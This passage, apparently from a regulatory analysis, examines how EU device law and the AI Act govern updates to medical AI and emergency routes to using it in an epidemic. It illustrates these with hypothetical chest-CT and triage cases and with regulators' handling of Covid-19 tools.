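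Much medical AI is frozen at release, so it does not learn by itself. Its developers retrain it in-house and send out a new version. Article 43(4) does not mention this method, but the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the maker planned in the first assessment, whether or not the system learns on its own. MDCG's statement about the device rules is narrower and concerns systems that keep learning. A maker of frozen software should therefore ask its notified body to confirm that its planned changes are acceptable under both laws.

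A maker can plan the kind of update a new variant will need before that variant exists. It could commit to retraining the same network on newly collected scans, testing each version on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones, and withholding any version that misses more than a stated share of infections in either set. The notified body would then approve the testing procedure without having seen the scans. Khan and Saeed note that the AI Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be. MDCG expects future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

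The United States has a more developed system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices there, finalised its guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024. According to Khan and Saeed, the maker uses such a plan to list the modifications it expects, explain how it will make and validate them, and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. In 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued principles that limit these plans to changes within the device's original intended purpose. The FDA alone reviews the American plans, whereas dozens of notified bodies may each form their own view of how broad a European plan can be.

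American makers have been slow to use the option. Khan and Saeed cite a study that found few such plans among the machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, want regulators to rely on these plans for generative AI, which can give different answers to the same question. They also acknowledge that the underlying models evolve and that little may be known about their training data. If another company decides how a model changes, the device maker can hardly write a plan for those changes.

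Even a well-planned change can cause harm outside the product. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan and improves its accuracy for older patients. The ward system now receives scores that differ from those in its tests, and it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring makers to look for interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, as part of monitoring after release. MDCG considers this the main addition to the device rules on monitoring.

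### The chest-CT reader meets a new variant

Suppose the company first sells its CT program in October 2028, as a class IIa second opinion for adults. The high-risk duties already apply by then. The first assessment included a change plan, which lets the company retrain the network on new scans as long as each version detects at least 88% of infections in testing. The plan also lets the company set the alarm threshold, the score above which the program reports a probable infection, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

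In January 2029, a new variant appears that leaves fainter marks on the lungs, and the program's detection rate falls from 90% to 78%. Both laws require the company to correct a product that no longer meets the requirements, so it can't leave the old version in use. In February, it retrains the network on scans from six hospitals, which raises the rate to 91%.

The retraining follows the plan, so the AI Act requires no new assessment. Without a plan, the company would need a new assessment under Khan and Saeed's reading, but probably not under CERRE's approach if testing revealed no new risk. Under the MDR, the class IIa program has no product certificate to amend, and the notified body has little reason to reassess a change it has already accepted. If the company had no plan and sold the class III version, which hospitals use to allocate intensive care beds, it would need the notified body's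 approval because retraining can affect performance.

In March, doctors ask for fewer missed cases, and the company lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing the network. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are infected, the program now misses 5 infections instead of 9, but false alarms rise from 90 to 180. If a hospital moves every flagged patient to the infection ward, some of the 90 additional uninfected patients may catch the disease there.

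This change goes beyond the plan and alters the company's declared accuracy, so it is probably a substantial modification that needs a new assessment under the AI Act. CERRE counts changes to safety thresholds among those that can affect compliance. In an example about recruitment software, it notes that moving a cut-off can shift the risks even if the code and training data stay the same. Under the MDR, the company must report the change, and the notified body decides whether it is significant enough to assess. The class III version would need approval. If the company had stopped at 0.4, the plan would have covered the change.

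In May, the company adds children to the intended population. This changes the intended purpose, so the AI Act requires a new assessment even if the network is unchanged and performs well. The definition might have allowed the company to plan the extension from the start, but it had no children's scans to support it. Under the MDR, the company needs clinical evidence for children and must report the new intended use. The notified body must assess that evidence for either version, although the device class stays the same.

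### How long assessment takes, and who can do it

In Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), the average time to a new MDR certificate was 13 to 18 months in 48% of responses, longer than that in 22%, and less than six months in 14%. For the IVDR, it was 13 to 18 months in 61% of responses.

An earlier Commission survey produced similar results. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract to certify both a quality system and a product, and 29% took 19 to 24 months. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, which uses the same data from February 2025, reports that signing the contract took less than two months in 64% of cases. Part of the delay came from manufacturers, who had the work for 58% of the time on average. Incomplete applications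 were the most common reason for refusal.

These figures cover devices of all kinds. Software needs no sterile packaging or production line, which should make its assessment quicker, but the AI requirements will add work. The figures are also for new certificates, so they are a better guide for a newcomer than for a company updating its software.

Costs are less clear. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) explains that notified bodies prepare quotations so differently that makers lack a reliable estimate of the total. The regulation, which applies from 25 February 2027, requires quotations to include an overall estimate and possible extras, and notified bodies must warn makers in advance of any increase above 10%. They must also publish their median costs and assessment times every year, starting by 30 April 2028. Because these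 reports will group costs by legal procedure, they may still not show the cost of assessing software.

The regulation also sets maximum times:

| Stage | First assessment | Change to a certified product or system |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the application or planned change | 30 days | 30 days |
| Assessment | 120 days for the quality system and, usually in parallel, 90 days for the product | 90 days, if needed |
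| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 20 days, if needed |
| Longest total without pauses | 170 days | 140 days |

The time limit pauses while the notified body waits for the manufacturer's answers. This can happen up to four times in each part of a first assessment and up to five times when the notified body assesses a change. The notified body and the manufacturer agree how long each pause lasts.

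If the CT company submits its extension to children on 1 May 2029 and the notified body treats it as a change, the approval and amended certificate could take until 18 September without any pauses. But if the extension is a substantial modification, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment. The European Commission applies the longer limits wherever a new procedure is necessary, so the date would then be 18 October. Either wait would be much shorter than 13 to 18 months, but the wave could still have passed by then.

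Notified bodies will have to meet these limits with fewer people. Team-NB reports that the number of employees who assess conformity fell by 8% in 2025 and the number of subcontractors by 21%, the first decline in more than ten years. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counts 53 notified bodies in March 2026, of which 52 could certify under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. By the end of February, manufacturers had submitted 31,902 MDR applications, and notified bodies had issued 18,239 certificates. The difference does not equal the backlog, because the applications include requests for changes and applications that were refused or withdrawn, and one application can lead to several certificates.

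The number of notified bodies that can assess AI may be well below 53, because the authorities must first check a body's competence against parts of the AI Act, and the totals do not show how many have passed. Every device body that wants to assess high-risk AI must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Designation will depend partly on the technology, since the European Parliament and Council created separate codes for AI that processes images, AI that processes signals and audio, and generative AI. A body designated only for image software could not assess a cough detector or a chatbot.

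Under the preamble to the July amendment, existing device bodies may assess AI for 18 months, until January 2028, which is six months before the duties for medical devices begin. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying for designation but no end to this power. Since a preamble cannot override an article, a body that applies in time can probably continue while it waits for a decision. If the authorities took the preamble literally, only bodies that already had their designation could assess medical AI in August 2028.

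### Products already on the market

The exemption in Article 111(2) for products already on sale ends if a product's design changes significantly on or after the application date, 2 August 2028. Makers therefore have a reason to finish major redesigns before then.

If the company had first sold its CT program in June 2028, it would have been exempt from the duties at first, but the retraining in February 2029 could have ended that exemption. The AI Act does not define a significant design change or equate it with a substantial modification. The company could argue that only the network's numerical weights had changed, not its structure. That argument is weak, because the weights determine every result the program gives. The Act's preamble is also stricter than the article, since the exemption there lasts only as long as the design "remains unchanged".

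A change plan would hardly help, because the program never had an AI Act assessment in which the company could have set out planned changes. Extending the program to children might not end the exemption if the company changed only the instructions, since Article 111(2) refers to design and not to intended purpose. A court might not accept that result, and in practice the company would want to retrain the program on children's scans anyway.

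Once the exemption ends, the company must meet all the duties at once, including those on training data it collected years earlier. It therefore has an incentive to leave the old model unchanged. This does little harm if the disease is stable, but it is dangerous if the program has begun to miss more than a fifth of infections. The device rules would still require the company to act, but it could withdraw the program instead of improving it.

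### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad update

MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026), a statement from the makers' association, says European assessment has long been criticised as unpredictable, inconsistent and burdensome. The association welcomes the new time limits but wants a broader revision of the device rules. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of those rules. The finding covers devices in general, so it is only indirect evidence about updates to outbreak software.

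The makers have a good case against waiting when a variant has made the old version worse. Suppose the hospitals that use the CT program together see 10,000 infected patients a day, and the old version misses 2,200 of them while the retrained one misses 900. Each day of waiting then means 1,300 more missed infections.

But the company knows the second figure only from its own tests, and many Covid-19 models performed worse in practice than their developers had reported. If the company's new scans came mostly from one region, the retrained program might detect only 70% of infections elsewhere. Releasing it everywhere could then lead to as many as 800 more missed infections a day. A faulty update can reach every hospital overnight, so it can harm more patients than one doctor who misjudges scans.

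Both sides need trustworthy evidence quickly, but an assessment takes five or six months. A change plan suits the problem better because the notified body approves the test before the emergency and the maker can run it within days. Its weakness is that the maker still chooses the new scans and evaluates its own results. A notified body could reduce this weakness by accepting only plans in which independent hospitals hold the test scans and report the results. Change plans do not help the developer of an entirely new tool, who has no earlier assessment to build on and must either complete the ordinary procedure or seek emergency permission.

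## Legal routes for using a tool before ordinary assessment

Suppose that in January 2029 a network of eight public hospitals wants a new triage model running within three weeks. The model uses breathing rate, oxygen level, age and existing illnesses to rank patients arriving in the emergency departments by urgency. It is a class IIb or class III device and is also covered by point 5(d) of Annex III. The company that built it has only just applied to a notified body, and the ordinary assessment will take months. EU law offers several ways to use the model sooner, though legislators designed most of them for other situations.

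### National derogations under the device rules

The most direct route is a derogation, which is permission to use a product before the ordinary conformity assessment is complete. Article 59 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, lets a member state's device authority authorise a specific device on its own territory. The authority must have a duly justified request, and using the device must be in the interest of public health or patient safety or health. Article 54 of the IVDR gives authorities the same power over tests, including the software that reads them.

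With a derogation, the company could supply the model to all eight hospitals, and doctors could use it in ordinary care without enrolling patients in a study. The company could not add the CE marking, which requires completing the assessment procedure. A hospital in another country could not use the model unless that country's authority also agreed.

Article 59 sets no deadline for the decision and no maximum duration for the permission. How quickly a decision comes therefore depends on the authority. One whose staff understand machine learning might decide in a week, while another might take longer because it first has to find someone who can assess the validation report.

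Because the authority permits a "specific device", it is unclear whether the permission still covers the software after the company retrains the model. The authority could avoid this problem by listing the permitted updates in its decision, much as a notified body accepts a change plan.

### Extending a derogation to the whole EU

The European Commission can extend a national derogation to the whole EU in exceptional cases, but its *Guidelines on the adoption of Union-wide derogations for medical devices* (2020) describe this as a last resort. A member state must first have granted a derogation and notified the Commission. The Commission then asks the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) whether the device matters beyond that country, and checks that the other member states have received the manufacturer's documents and the national authority's assessment of them.

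To get the extension, the maker must also have done what could reasonably be expected to finish the ordinary assessment, unless exceptional circumstances prevented it. The device must be of vital importance and have no suitable substitute, and there must be no sign that similar or earlier devices harmed patients. The European Commission also wants a statement from a health institution explaining why no alternative is suitable, and a plan for bringing the device into compliance or withdrawing it when the permission ends.

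Normally a committee of member-state representatives gives its opinion before the Commission acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt a measure that applies immediately and submit it to the committee within 14 days. If the committee's opinion is negative, the Commission must repeal the measure. An extension should normally last no more than six months, and member states may add stricter conditions.

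These criteria suit ventilators better than software. The European Commission presents the EU-wide derogation as a way to address shortages of vital devices, but a company can copy an approved triage program for every hospital in the EU at almost no cost. To qualify, a new model therefore has to do something that neither the approved programs nor a nurse with a paper triage scale can do. The hospitals' best argument is that the existing tools were built before the new disease appeared and may rank its patients badly, which is plausible but hard to prove in the first weeks of an epidemic.

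The guidelines do not bind a national authority deciding only for its own territory. The authority would probably ask similar questions anyway, if only because the Commission will need the answers if anyone later proposes an extension.

### Why Article 46 of the AI Act does not help

The AI Act has its own derogation. Under Article 46(1), a market surveillance authority may authorise a high-risk AI system for exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health, while the provider completes the assessment. Under Article 46(2), law enforcement and civil protection authorities facing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

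Medical devices cannot use either option. Under Article 46(7), only the derogations in the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which include the device rules, apply to high-risk AI related to products covered by those laws. The European Parliament and Council did not change Article 46 in July 2026. The triage model also falls under Annex III, but this makes no difference because paragraph 7 covers any high-risk AI related to these products, however many tests for high-risk status it meets.

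This lets the company make one request to one authority, but it loses the option of asking for permission afterwards. A civil protection authority could use a new AI system for dispatching ambulances at once if the system was not a medical device, but it would need prior permission for one that also diagnosed callers.

Article 46 can still be used for tools that are high risk only because of Annex III, such as non-medical software that a ministry uses to decide who is eligible for a vaccine. It saves little time, however, because the provider already carries out its own assessment without a notified body, and the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the AI Act's requirements.

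### What a device derogation leaves in force

Neither the device rules nor the AI Act states whether a derogation under Article 59 of the MDR also lifts the AI Act's other duties. The better reading is that it lifts only the conformity assessment procedure. Article 59 is an exception to Article 52, which sets out those procedures, and the maker must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. The AI requirements form part of the same assessment, so the derogation also lifts the notified body's prior check of them. But the duty to meet them comes from other articles of the AI Act, and no derogation in the device rules refers to those articles.

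The AI requirements still apply when the assessment is waived. A company could argue otherwise because Article 43(3) makes them "part of that assessment", but this confuses an obligation with the way someone checks it. Article 46 separates the two by letting a provider postpone the procedure only for a system that already complies.

An authority that applies Article 46 to a non-medical AI system must first be satisfied about its data, accuracy and human oversight, but Article 59 does not require a device authority to check the AI requirements. The triage model could therefore be used on wards without anyone outside the company having checked its training data for bias, although the company itself would still be legally required to do so. A careful authority would ask for evidence of this check as a condition of its permission.

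The hospitals must still follow the model's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. Because the model is also an Annex III system, a public hospital must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 lets a deployer skip notifying the authority of that assessment in the case covered by Article 46(1), but it does not mention device derogations.

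### Models that a hospital makes for itself

The network could avoid asking anyone for permission if its own staff built the model. Article 5(5) of the MDR, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts devices made and used only within health institutions from everything except the general safety and performance requirements, if the institution meets several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
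- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in its documents why no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients, or meets them well enough.
- It documents the design, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for the authority to check them.
- It publishes a declaration identifying the device and explaining any safety requirement that the device does not fully meet.
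- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

For a new disease, the condition on equivalent devices is easiest to meet in the first weeks, when nobody sells a suitable product. It becomes harder to meet once a company sells one, and a product sold under a derogation may already count. The hospital could then lose its justification, even though the exemption has no expiry date. The IVDR has a similar exemption for tests, but its condition on equivalent devices does not apply until the end of 2030.

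The eight hospitals can probably share the model if they all belong to one legal entity. If each is a separate entity, the team that built the model cannot give it to the other seven hospitals. Each hospital could train its own copy without breaching the wording of the rule, but this would produce eight models, each fitted to about an eighth of the patients.

Three weeks may be enough to train a model but is very little time to set up a quality management system, so the exemption favours university hospitals that already make software. They would still have to meet the AI Act's duties for triage systems, though without involving a notified body.

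### Clinical investigations

In a clinical investigation, the maker tests a device on patients to gather evidence for its conformity assessment. The device does not need the CE marking, but it must already meet the safety and performance requirements, except for the aspects under study. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and the expected benefits must justify the risks.

The authority has 10 days to tell the sponsor whether the application is complete. Under Article 70 of the MDR, a study of non-invasive class IIa or IIb software can generally begin once the authority validates the application, unless an ethics committee objects or national law is stricter. For class III software, the sponsor must wait for authorisation, which can take another 45 days, or 65 if the authority consults experts. A study of a triage model might therefore begin within three weeks if the model is class IIb,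 but probably not if it is class III.

Consent is a bigger obstacle to using the model on everyone. A qualified member of the study team must interview each patient, check that the patient has understood and give them adequate time to decide. If an emergency department sees 300 patients a day and each interview takes 15 minutes, the interviews take 75 hours of staff time a day. Patients can also refuse, and a queue that ranks only those who agreed is not much use for triage.

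Article 68 of the MDR allows researchers to seek consent afterwards in an emergency, but only if the patient cannot consent because of a sudden, serious condition and there is no time to reach a legal representative. The study must also be expected to benefit the patient directly, add only minimal risk compared with standard treatment, and be of a kind that researchers can conduct only in emergencies. These rules may cover unconscious patients, but they exclude breathless patients who can still talk, who are much more common in an epidemic.

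### The AI Act's research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts AI systems built specifically and used solely for scientific research and development. A university could rely on this exemption for a model used to study how the disease progresses. The triage model does not qualify, even if a paper is published about its results, because its purpose is to decide which patient a doctor sees first.

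Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption would let the company run the model on last month's records and compare its rankings with what happened to the patients. But it expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. It also ends when the company supplies the model to the hospitals for first use for its intended purpose, which the Act defines as putting it into service.

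It is less clear what happens if the hospitals run the model on live arrivals but hide its rankings from staff. This resembles laboratory work because nobody's treatment changes, but the model is processing real patients' data in a working department to see how it performs there. Osborne Clarke's *Medical devices, diagnostics and pharma win concessions in EU Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) reports that the Commission's staff committed to clearer guidance on both exemptions, including for medical devices. Neither exemption affects the device rules or data protection law.

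### Sandboxes and real-world testing

In an AI regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a provider while the provider develops and tests a system for a limited time. The two agree on a plan, which may include tests with real patients. Article 57 of the AI Act, as amended, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027.

A provider in a sandbox that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the AI Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. At the end of its participation it receives a report, which notified bodies must consider favourably to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A sandbox can therefore shorten the ordinary procedure, but the provider must still complete it. The sandbox would help the network most if the company had joined before the epidemic.

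Article 60 allows testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Until July 2026 it covered only Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council then extended it to products under the Section A laws, including medical devices. The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If the authority does not respond, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Testing may last six months, and the provider can extend it once for another six.

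Medical devices tested this way must still comply with the rules on clinical investigations. According to recital 26 of the amending law, the extension does not affect other EU or national law on real-world testing of these products. The company would need to satisfy both sets of rules, and the 30 days alone could exceed the network's deadline.

The European Parliament and Council allow testing only before the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. The people affected must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must also ensure that staff can effectively reverse or disregard the system's output. If a model wrongly moves a patient down the queue, staff can move the patient back up, but they can't reverse the patient's deterioration during two hours in the waiting room. A testing plan could address this by having a nurse assess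 every patient first and letting the model only raise a patient's priority, although raising one patient's priority would still move others down the queue.

The hospitals also could not turn the test into routine care by renewing it. Once they rely on the model to manage every arriving patient, they are using it for its intended purpose, even if the contract still calls this a test.

### Health-emergency law and the proposed revision

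After Covid-19, the EU adopted three regulations on health emergencies, none of which waives conformity assessment. Regulation 2022/2371 lets the Commission recognise an EU-wide public health emergency, which allows other measures to begin. Under Regulation 2022/2372, the Council can then activate joint purchasing, supply monitoring and emergency research funding for medical countermeasures, which include devices. Regulation 2022/123 makes the European Medicines Agency (EMA) responsible for monitoring shortages of critical devices in such an emergency.

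Formal recognition by the Commission would make it easier to argue that a derogation serves public health, but Article 59 does not require it, so a national authority can act without waiting for it. The three regulations are mainly about getting enough of a product to the places that need it, which is seldom a problem with software.

The memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) describes simplifying the device rules while taking health emergencies into account. The EMA would help national authorities coordinate derogations from conformity assessment "and possibly other requirements". That phrase suggests that future derogations could go beyond the conformity assessment procedure, which is all that Article 59 now covers. Coordination would also be useful because 27 countries could now each examine the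 same triage model and reach different conclusions.

The European Commission also wants to widen the expertise on the EU's expert panels, which have their secretariat at the EMA, and give them a larger role in advising on regulatory decisions. The panels could then help an authority that has nobody able to assess a neural network, provided they can answer within days.

None of this is law yet. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final version.

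### The hospital network's options

The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply and that the network wants the model to rank every arrival.

| Route | Who decides | Ranking every arrival within three weeks? | How long it lasts | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National derogation | Device authority | Possible | As the authority decides | Showing the need with little evidence |
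| EU-wide extension | Commission | Unlikely | Normally up to six months | Needs a national derogation first |
| AI Act, Article 46 | Nobody | No | Not applicable | Excludes medical devices |
| In-house device | The network itself | Possible if its own staff built the model | No fixed limit | Quality system, single legal entity |
| Clinical investigation | Device authority and ethics committee | No, only enrolled patients | Length of the study | Consent |
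| Research exemptions | No prior approval under the AI Act | No | Until the model is put into service | No use in care |
| Sandbox | Sandbox authority | No | As the plan states | Agreeing the plan, testing only |
| Real-world testing | Market surveillance authority | No | Six months, renewable once | 30-day review and consent |

Because a company built the model, the network's only realistic option is a national derogation. The company can prepare by starting to test the model on stored records on the first day, which Article 2(8) allows, and sending the results to the authority in the second week.

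Those results will be imprecise. Suppose the hospitals have records of 4,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorated within a day, and the model gave 20 of those a low priority. Its miss rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 15%. If nurses using the paper scale miss 12%, the authority cannot tell whether the model is better or worse.

An authority could still grant permission for eight weeks, require the hospitals to record every case in which a nurse overruled the ranking, and use those records to decide on renewal. By then it would have several times as many patients to count. Article 59 does not require an authority to set such conditions, and one under pressure from hospitals and ministers might grant open-ended permission instead.

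## What regulators did with AI tools during Covid-19

When Covid-19 reached Europe in early 2020, many makers of medical software could sell it without involving an authority or a notified body. The MDR did not yet apply, and the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. Makers of AI software therefore needed emergency permission less than they would today. The best-documented AI tools of the first wave reached hospitals with an ordinary CE marking.

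### The law in 2020 and 2021

Medical software still came under Directive 93/42/EEC. According to *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*, a summary of British guidance by the law firm CMS, stand-alone software fell into class I, IIa or IIb, and software meant to "allow direct diagnosis" was in class IIa. A program that reported pneumonia was plainly diagnosing directly, but a maker could argue that one that measured how much of the lung looked diseased left the diagnosis to the doctor. A maker that chose class I needed clinical evidence, but nobody else had to review it before sale.

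The MDR and its stricter Rule 11 were due to replace the directive on 26 May 2020. The European Union's *Regulation 2020/561* (2020), which took effect on 24 April, postponed this by a year. MedTech Europe's *Medical Devices Regulation* (2020) explains that the old directives stayed fully in force until 26 May 2021. The delay mattered a great deal to software makers, although legislators were not thinking mainly of software. A company that finished a CT program in the summer of 2020 could still classify it under the old rules, whereas Rule 11 would have required a notified body to assess it.

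The same regulation brought forward Article 59 of the MDR, on derogations. Member states could already grant national derogations under the directives, so the main change was that the Commission could extend one to the whole EU. The text adopted by the Council of the EU cites possible EU-wide shortages of vitally important devices as the reason. Sidley's *COVID19 causes European Commission to propose postponement EU Medical Devices Regulation* (2020), a law firm's note from April, observed that the Commission had made no such proposal for the IVDR, which covers tests.

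Shortages had also prompted the European Commission to issue *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2020/403*, a non-binding text of 13 March 2020 on conformity assessment and market surveillance. Its preamble lists face masks, gloves, protective coveralls, eye protection, surgical masks and gowns. The Commission later decided that the conditions for exceptional market access no longer existed, according to *New EU Commission Recommendation for PPE and Medical Devices*, an article by the consultancy Critical Catalyst.

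### Emergency exemptions and software

Sidley reports that by April 2020, several member states had adopted national exemptions from CE marking and many manufacturers were applying for them. The reasons the Commission and the legislators gave for these measures apply far better to masks than to software.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) did address software explicitly. The UK left the EU in January 2020 but applied EU device law until the end of that year, and its own rules afterwards still followed the old EU directives. In its *Advice for manufacturers*, last updated in December 2021, MHRA told makers of unmarked Covid-19 software that they could apply for an exceptional use authorisation or a faster clinical investigation. If a product already had a marking and the maker made only a limited change, such as using it in a different clinical setting, the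 agency expected a risk assessment but no application.

The MHRA was most specific about apps that read lateral flow tests, the rapid strips that people used at home. It refused to consider readers that claimed to work with any brand of test. For each brand, the maker had to try its software on at least 100 positive, 1,000 negative and 50 void samples that were not used to develop the model. The targets were correct readings for 97% of the positive samples and 99.9% of the negative ones.

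These sample sizes were large enough to show that an app was inaccurate, but too small to confirm that an accurate one met the targets. If an app recognised 97 of 100 positive samples, its true rate could be from about 91% to 99%. If it misread one of 1,000 negative samples, its true error rate could be as high as 0.56%. Among 100,000 uninfected people, that would mean 560 false positives instead of the target of 100. The MHRA required makers to report these margins of error along with the results.

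On paper, a maker seeking emergency permission for a test reader had to meet numerical targets, while a maker that placed its CT program in class I could set its own targets. The guidance does not name any software that received an exemption, so it shows only that exemptions were available for software. On this evidence, governments designed the exemptions mainly for scarce physical goods, and AI developers generally had an easier way onto the market.

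### Chest-imaging software

The Belgian program icolung shows how quickly a maker could get a CE marking. The hospital UZ Brussel, the university KU Leuven, the company icometrix and a research group at VUB, Brussels' Dutch-speaking university, set up the project in March 2020, according to VUB's *Belgian initiative for AI lung scan analysis*. The research centre imec announced the marking on 23 April in *icolung for chest CT in COVID-19 receives CE marking* (2020). The program measured lung damage on the CT scans of patients already in hospital, which imec said could help with assessment, triage and follow-up.

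*Regulatory information*, from NICE, the British institute that evaluates treatments and technologies, lists icolung as a class I device, although it dates the marking to May. A class I program of this kind needed no notified body, which explains how the partners could release a marked product less than two months after forming the project.

An EU project page on CORDIS reports that over 65 hospitals worldwide had access to the software before the EU began funding further work, and VUB describes a rollout to 800 European hospitals. VUB also quoted a researcher as saying that icolung could detect Covid-19 patients at an early stage, which is a bolder claim than measuring damage in patients already diagnosed. If icometrix had made the same claim in its instructions, class I would have been hard to defend, but a partner's remark to a news office does not define the intended purpose.

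In the same month, another AI product for chest images entered the market with a certificate in a higher class, IIa. Red dot, from the London company behold.ai, identifies normal chest X-rays so that staff can turn sooner to patients who may have Covid-19 (HospiMedica, *AI-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis Technology Secures CE Mark Approval*, 2020). Class IIa required certification by a notified body, which usually takes many months, so the company had probably applied before the virus was known.

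The difference in class is understandable under the directive, because red dot's purpose was to diagnose an X-ray as normal. It is harder to justify by risk, because a doctor could make the same kind of mistake with either tool, sending a patient home because red dot missed something or because icolung measured too little damage.

A company that launched an equivalent of icolung today would have to place it in class IIa or higher, because its measurements inform treatment. Class IIb is quite possible. According to NICE, the Dutch chest-CT program Veye Chest was already in that class under the MDR in October 2020, when certification under the new rules was still voluntary. The Indian company Qure.ai announced the same class for its products, which include chest X-ray and CT readers, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). The program would also be a high-risk AI system, subject to the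 AI Act's duties from August 2028.

Article 120 of the MDR, as later amended, lets makers keep selling until the end of 2028 some programs that they declared to be class I before 26 May 2021. To qualify, a maker must have applied to a notified body by May 2024, signed a contract with one by that September, and not significantly changed the program's design or purpose. An AI tool from the first wave could therefore stay on sale for more than eight years before a notified body finishes assessing it.

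### Symptom checkers and contact-tracing apps

Symptom checkers were even easier to build. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* describes a Google search in April 2020 that found ten free checkers, from providers including Apple, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Ada and Babylon. For comparison, the researchers wrote two simple checkers, each only a few lines of code, that matched a user's symptoms against frequencies published by the World Health Organization.

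Many of these products could enter the British market without outside review. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024), which tested such tools on heart attacks rather than Covid-19, found that most were class I devices certified by their own makers. All the tools had terms of use stating that they did not give medical diagnosis or advice. An earlier review, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (2022), objected that the tools do give users diagnoses and recommendations despite such disclaimers, and called for regulators to examine them before release.

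The German regulator, BfArM, would not have accepted a disclaimer either. Its *Guidance on Medical Apps* warns that BfArM disregards the statement "This is not a medical device" if the maker states or implies a medical purpose elsewhere.

Finland's national symptom checker, Omaolo, is a class IIa medical device, according to *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* (2023). It draws on medical guidelines through a decision-support engine, with a separate algorithm for each set of symptoms. A similar product launched today would need assessment by a notified body, but it would be a high-risk AI system only if it made inferences from the guidelines instead of following fixed rules.

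Britain also treated its contact-tracing app as a medical device. *Mobile Phone Apps Become Medical Devices* (Emmerich, 2021), a presentation from the engineering firm Zühlke, describes the NHS COVID-19 app as a class I device because it let users check their symptoms and deal with tests, not because of its tracing function. That function used a fixed rule, which counted a contact as risky if it lasted more than 15 minutes at less than two metres. The app launched nationally on 24 September 2020, about four months after technical work began, and reached some 28 million installations. UKHSA's *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice* confirms that a government body was the manufacturer, so the state both ordered the app and was responsible for its conformity.

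The developers released a new version every week, adapting the app to the variant first found in Kent and adding support for lateral flow tests. In class I, the manufacturer could judge for itself whether each change was acceptable. If the EU's current rules applied, the symptom check would be at least class IIa, and the manufacturer would have to report substantial changes to a notified body. Most weekly releases would probably not be substantial. The tracing rule is not AI, so the AI Act would add no requirements for that part of the app.

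BfArM's general criteria leave more doubt about whether an app that only traces contacts is a medical device. Under them, software that monitors people and collects data can qualify if the results influence a diagnosis. An alert that prompts someone to get tested influences a diagnosis, if only indirectly.

### Emergency authorisation in the United States

The FDA could issue an emergency use authorisation for a product that might be effective, if the known and potential benefits outweighed the risks and no adequate approved alternative was available. In March 2021, it authorised an armband from the company Tiger Tech that used machine learning to look for signs of infection in the wearer's pulse, but only for screening, not diagnosis. Companies could also still obtain ordinary clearance. Banga (2020) reported in *Intrasense obtains CE mark for its CT scanner protocol designed for COVID-19*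 that the French company Intrasense received clearance for its Covid-19 CT software in May 2020, at the same time as its CE marking. By then, icolung was also available to American hospitals, according to King's College London's *Icolung, an imaging AI tool for chest CT* (2020). The standard for emergency authorisation was low, but the FDA decided on each product itself, published its reasons for hospitals to read, and could withdraw the permission when the emergency ended. In Europe, no authority made a comparable decision before a class I product was sold.

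### The quality of the published models

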